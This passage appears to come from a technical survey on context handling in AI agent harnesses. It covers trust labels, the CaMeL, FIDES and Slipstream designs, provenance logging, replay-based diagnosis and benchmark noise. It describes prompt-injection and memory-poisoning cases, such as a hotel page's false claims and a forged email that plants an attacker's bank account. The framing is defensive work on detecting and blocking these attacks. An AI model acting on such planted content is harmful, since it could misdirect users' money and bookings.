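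If the harness puts this summary in a user message, the hotel's false claim gets the user's authority. Putting it in one of the model's own messages, which have no authority under the Spec, means the user's budget loses its authority too. Suppose we label the user's messages with authority level 2 and the web page with level 0. The summariser read both, so the whole summary gets the lower level, min(2, 0) = 0. That is safe, but the agent no longer has any valid instruction to book a hotel.

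The harness should therefore pin the user's message at level 2 and have a model summarise the page separately at level 0. Code can then limit each item's effect.

| Item | Made from | Level | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | User | 2 | Choosing actions and setting limits |
| The price of €140 | Web page | 0 | Filling in the booking, after a check against the €150 limit |
| "This hotel fits the budget" | User and web page | 0 | Comparing hotels |
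| The account number | Web page | 0 | Showing to the user |
| "The deposit is approved" | Web page | 0 | None, because only the user can approve it |

If the user approves a deposit to that account, the approval is a new item at level 2, and it should cover only that deposit. The labels don't show whether the hotel will charge €140. To find out, the agent needs a more reliable source, such as a quote from the booking system.

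Copying the user's whole message prevents the page from influencing which of the user's rules are kept. If the summariser chose which rules to copy into the summary, the page could influence that choice, and the summariser might leave out the sentence about asking first, even if only lines that matched the user's words exactly got level 2. The separate list of rules in *Lost in Context Compaction* is nearly as safe, but its extractor also receives the assistant's previous message, so a page could influence the list if it led the agent to suggest a rule and the user agreed.

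### CaMeL and the cost of strict separation

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses labels as part of a design in which untrusted text can't choose the agent's actions:

1. One model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a program of tool calls.
2. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the outside content and extracts the values that the program needs, such as a price.
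3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from.
4. Before a call with consequences, it checks the values against a policy, for instance that the recipient of a payment must come from a trusted source.

The web page in the Lisbon example could supply a false price but couldn't add a bank transfer to the program. FIDES, another system, also labels values and checks them when the agent calls a tool.

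Zhang and colleagues compared CaMeL with other defences. The table gives averages over their five models.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeed | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks where each tool result begins and ends | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's isolator | Removes suspicious text (the detector above) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
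| Progent | Checks tool calls against a written policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Requires evidence for each consequential call | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Controls which values can reach a call | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, including false claims about facts, but its agents completed only about one normal task in seven. Some of the protection probably comes from this inactivity, since an agent that issues few refunds has few chances to issue a wrong one. The drop in completed tasks may also be unusually large here, because the tasks depend on amounts and recipients that the agent discovers as it works, and because Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's policies and trust labels themselves. The drop should be smaller for tasks whose steps are clear from the request.

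Repeating the user's request is the simplest defence in the table, and it reduced attacks by more than a third without lowering the number of normal tasks completed. This result supports restating the goal late in the context more directly than the earlier experiments with plans did. The benefit may not carry over to models with stronger hierarchy training. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-priority instruction helped the original GPT-5 Mini with little loss of its other abilities, but after training, such additions helped little and reduced those abilities more.

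Zhang and colleagues suggest that a harness check each consequential value and accept it only from a source with the authority to set it, rather than apply the strictest policy to everything. In the refund case, the amount would have to come from the order record, while the agent could use the buyer's words in its description of the dispute. Someone still has to decide which sources may set each value, and this takes more work than listing permitted tools.

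### Untrusted text in a memory store

A sentence planted on a web page normally affects one session. In memory poisoning, the agent saves the sentence as a note, and it can return in every later session, even after the page's owner has removed the original. For example, an agent that handles invoices reads a forged email saying that a supplier has changed banks, and it records the new account number. A month later, the harness loads that note with the others. The email is no longer in the context, so the account number looks like an established fact.

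Nakayashiki's experiment with the withdrawn discount ban showed that agents can't be relied on to check where such a note came from. The note in that experiment was outdated rather than forged, but an agent can't tell the difference without opening the source.

The memory store therefore has to save the source and trust level with each note, and loading a note must not raise its level. When software merges two notes, the result takes the lower of their levels. Only confirmation by the user or a trusted record should raise a note's level. For the changed account, that could mean calling the supplier on a number the company already had, since a number in the forged email would lead back to the attacker.

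These rules also restrict harmless notes. Once an agent has read one web page, everything it writes in the same context drops to the page's level, including a note that the user prefers morning flights. The harness can avoid this by having a model write notes about the user in a separate call that contains only the user's messages. This is harder for a research agent, because almost all its notes come from the web. If notes had separate labels for authority and reliability, the agent could still use a well-supported finding in a report, while the harness would stop the same note from triggering a payment.

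KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on memory and context in OpenAI's revised Model Spec. Under this section, a model should distinguish what the user stated from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks the user before paying one with changed bank details. It can do this only if the old details are still stored, and a system that overwrites outdated entries would have deleted them. The model also shouldn't save a one-off request as a lasting preference. Otherwise, after a user approves one changed account, the agent might stop asking about the next.

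## Recording and testing what the model saw

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces part of this to a bug in how the harness built the context. The harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it cleared that reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. To users, this looked like a weaker model. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

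Many different faults can produce the same wrong answer. An agent that refunds the wrong amount may have believed a false claim, lost the order record in a summary, or retrieved an old version of the record. It may also have had the right record in its context and misread it, which would be the model's own mistake. To find out which happened, a team needs three records:

- the exact context of each call, including the tool definitions and the order of the items
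- the source, version and trust label of each item
- every deletion and summary, along with the text it replaced

Recording what the model saw in each call takes less space than it seems to, because most of the text repeats earlier calls. The harness can store each item once and record which items each call included.

### Which version the agent received

ContextNest, the system that Sulpovar and colleagues designed, records sources and versions for an organisation's documents:

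1. An author writes a document with a header that gives its type, tags and version. The eight types include glossary entries, prompts and instructions for fetching live data.
2. Someone other than the author approves the document. Agents can't receive drafts.
3. The agent requests documents with an expression such as "#runbook + #incident", which selects every published document with both tags. The same request at the same checkpoint always selects the same documents.
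4. Each version gets a hash, a short code computed from its contents and from the previous version's hash.
5. Each time someone publishes a document, the system saves a checkpoint that lists the current version and hash of every published document.
6. When an agent reads a document, the system records the version, checkpoint, author and time.

The hash of version n is

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ : content hash : version number : editor : time).

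Changing an old version, or the name of its editor, therefore breaks the chain from that point on. An auditor could look up which risk policy the purchasing agent had read and who had approved it.

This doesn't show that the model applied the policy properly, or that the policy was correct, because a reviewer can approve a false statement. With the default settings, the system publishes new documents automatically, so approval means little. Someone who can rewrite the whole store could also recompute every hash, so an organisation should keep a copy of a recent hash elsewhere. The trace ends when the agent receives the document, so if the harness later summarises it, the harness has to log the change.

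For live data, such as a list of open support tickets, the trace normally keeps only a hash of the result. A hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't reproduce the text, so an optional setting keeps the full result, for 30 days by default.

The evidence that ContextNest improves answers is weak, and the first author's company maintains the software. On 30 questions whose answers had changed between versions, a model answered 29 correctly with ContextNest's selection, 28 with BM25 over current and archived documents, and 27 with BM25 over current documents alone. These differences could easily be due to chance.

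A second test gives a better reason to log search results, which is that repeating a search later may not reproduce what the agent saw. Sulpovar and colleagues asked 50 questions 20 times each over 1,060 documents. ContextNest and BM25 always returned the same documents for a given question, while the results of an approximate embedding search varied on 40 of the questions. The researchers had deliberately rebuilt that search's index in different orders, so an ordinary system may vary less.

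### From a source to an action

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang et al.) describes a run as a graph of items and events, connected by nine kinds of link in four groups. In the case of the forged email about a supplier's bank account, the agent derives a note from the email and later copies the account number from the note into a payment call, which produces a payment.

| Links | Question | How to answer it |
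|---|---|---|
| Use, generate, update | Did the agent use, produce or replace this item? | Usually from the harness's log |
| Derive | Did this text come from that one? | By comparing them or tracking values between steps |
| Trigger, depend on | Would the agent have acted differently without it? | Usually by removing the item and replaying the step |
| Support, contradict, invalidate | Does the item justify, conflict with or cancel another? | By the judgment of a person or model |

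For the forged email, a log would show that the agent loaded the note and made the payment. Replaying the step without the note could show that the payment depended on it. Someone would still have to judge whether the email was good evidence for the new account.

More detailed logging can't answer the last two questions in the table. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on replay and on a consistent way to judge support. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what it used, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a note it never mentions. None of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues catalogue tests the whole chain from source to action.

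### Replaying a step with one change

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests how much each search result matters by deleting one of the ten documents returned at a search step, keeping everything before that step the same, and letting the agent continue from there. It repeats this for every document at every search step. The test can miss the importance of a fact that appears in two documents, since removing either one leaves the other.

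The test also works in reverse, by restoring an item. When Chen put a missing rule back into a summary, the violations stopped. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) tests a single decision, because a full rerun may diverge for unrelated reasons. It samples the decision several times with the original context and with an edited version, compares the results, and then classifies the faulty information as missing, degraded, buried or polluted.

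Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a transcript can't establish that something in the history caused a failure. They say a researcher should restore the agent's state, change only the history, and let the agent continue. The change can repair an error, insert one, substitute neutral text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. The source made a large difference in one experiment they cite, in which models openly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, tool or memory than when it appeared as their own thought.

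Restoring the state exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed all the differences. The test shows that restored copies need to be compared with the original run as well as with one another. It doesn't show how much such errors affect real agents, because it used a fixed script instead of a model and the final grades never changed.

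A model from an outside provider may also give different outputs for identical contexts. When it does, one replay proves little, and the test has to replay each context several times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

### Testing a summary

The simplest test of a summary is to plant facts in the history and ask the model for them after compaction, as Busch and colleagues did with CTXAgent. This test is easy to score but covers only the planted facts. A model may also recall a fact when asked but fail to apply it, as often happened with Gemini in the STALE tests.

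Comparing what the agent does with and without the summary is more informative. Min and colleagues did this at 590 compactions in AppWorld. The agent took up to five actions from the same point in the task, once with the full recent history and once with the new summary. With the summary, about 11 more actions per 100 failed at the first step, and repeated calls became more common from the second step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Min and colleagues recreated each starting state by repeating the earlier actions and didn't measure whether it matched the original.

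The comparison also helped Min and colleagues write a better compaction prompt. At each of 12 compactions, they generated three summaries and paired the one that caused the fewest failed or repeated actions with the one that caused the most. A model used these pairs to propose new prompts, and the researchers chose the one that worked best on a separate set of tasks. The new prompt raised success from 71.4% with OpenClaw's prompt to 77.1%, still below the 85.7% with the full history. With another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, it raised success from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% with the full history.

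### Checking a summary before using it

Normally an agent waits while the harness compacts its history, then continues from the summary. By then it is too late to see what it would have done with the full history. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, avoid this by letting the agent continue while another model call writes the summary:

1. When the context reaches a threshold, the summariser starts work on the existing history. The agent carries on with the full context.
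2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps, on average 2.1 on BrowseComp and 3.7 on SWE-bench Verified.
3. A judging model checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. It scores the summary out of ten.
4. If the score is at least seven, the agent continues from the summary plus its latest steps. Otherwise, the harness repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis. If that fails, it falls back on ordinary compaction.

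The researchers compared Slipstream with ordinary compaction using two open models and three thresholds per benchmark. Slipstream had a higher success rate in all 12 comparisons, by 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench and 1.3 to 4.6 on BrowseComp, and its runs took 11.3–39.7% less time. When the agent continued working but the harness accepted every summary without checking it, runs were faster but about as accurate as with ordinary compaction, so the accuracy gain came from checking the summaries. Most of the gain remained when much smaller models judged the summaries.

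These models compacted their context at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on SWE-bench, far earlier than most current agents do, so a check had more summaries to correct. The main comparison also doesn't show how closely Slipstream matches keeping the full history.

Slipstream can catch only mistakes that matter within the next few steps. On SWE-bench, 88% of the first visible errors after compaction appeared within three steps. But a rule about deleting emails might not matter for another hundred steps, so Slipstream could accept a summary that omits it, and pinning the rule would still be necessary.

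### Measurement errors

An agent can solve different tasks under two policies even when its success rates are similar, as happened with masking followed by a summary. Across the compression policies that Satish and colleagues compared, Qwen solved 2 to 7 SWE-bench tasks that it didn't solve with the full history, and failed 6 to 14 that it did. A task counted as solved if at least two of three attempts succeeded. Some of these differences would probably occur between two sets of runs with the same policy, so a study should measure that variation too.

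Average success rates also hide the loss of reliability that Min and colleagues found after compaction. In AppWorld, an agent with the full history solved 94.0% of tasks in at least one of two runs and 77.4% in both. With OpenClaw's summaries, those figures fell to 83.3% and 59.5%.

Small effects are easy to miss for the same reason. Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and several weeks of tests found no harm. Later, broader tests that removed individual lines of the prompt revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation. If an agent had an even chance of solving each of 500 tasks, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of 3.2 percentage points from chance alone. Real tasks are usually more predictable, but comparing a single run of each version may still not detect a 3% drop.

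Cost comparisons can be wrong when runs share a cache. Yang and colleagues first measured the extra cost of supplied code as 8% because their runs shared one. The figure rose to 36% when they counted as cached only the opening tokens of each call that matched the previous prompt in the same run. When they ran each version alone on a fresh server, the server's counts gave 29%.

Differences between harnesses can also be mistaken for differences between models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs each.

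| Model | Minimal harness | With retrieval, compression and retries | With checks and recovery added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Each model came first in one harness, though Kimi's lead in the middle column is only half a point. The comparison used closely ranked models and deliberately different harnesses, so it doesn't show that harnesses generally matter more than models.

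The effect of the harness varies between models and benchmarks. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% across four harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different harnesses rank the same models, and its estimates range from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another.

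Even a large difference in results may be partly noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's result by four tasks out of 15, but single-trial noise was about two tasks. Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a "Harness Card" with every score. To describe how the harness handles context, the card would list the window limit, the retrieval and compression rules, and any persistent memory.

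### Diagnosing one failed run

Chen and colleagues describe a real run in which a coding agent had to remove calls to a function from a.py and keep them in b.py. It finished editing a.py correctly. The harness then compacted the history into a summary that included an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent edited b.py as well, and the tests failed. Anyone who saw only the final code might conclude that the model had ignored the user.

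A team with complete records could start with the first wrong action, the edit to b.py, and read the exact context of the model call that produced it. Suppose that context contains the summary's broad instruction but nothing about keeping the calls in b.py. The team would then check the text that the summariser received. If that text still included the restriction, the error arose during compaction, not from retrieval or an outdated file.

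The team then restores the files and the harness to their state just before the edit. Restoring only the context would make the test misleading, because the agent would find b.py already changed. The team replays the call ten times with each of four contexts. The counts below are invented to show how to read such a test.

| Context | Replays in which the agent edits b.py |
|---|---|
| Original summary | 9 of 10 |
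| Summary with an unrelated sentence reworded | 9 of 10 |
| Summary with "everywhere" changed to "only in a.py" | 0 of 10 |
| Full history | 0 of 10 |

These results would mean that the word "everywhere" caused the edit. If the agent also edited b.py when given the full history, the model would more likely have misunderstood the task. If it made the edit when given the corrected summary but not the full history, the summary would have some other fault.

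Some of the replays with the corrected summary should continue until the tests run, in case the edit to a.py has a separate bug. The team can also summarise the original history ten more times. If most of the summaries make the same mistake, the compaction prompt or the summarising model needs to change. If only one does, a better prompt may not prevent the next rare error, and pinning the user's request would be safer. Before adopting either fix, the team should run it several times on a wider set of tasks and list which tasks start to pass and which start to fail.
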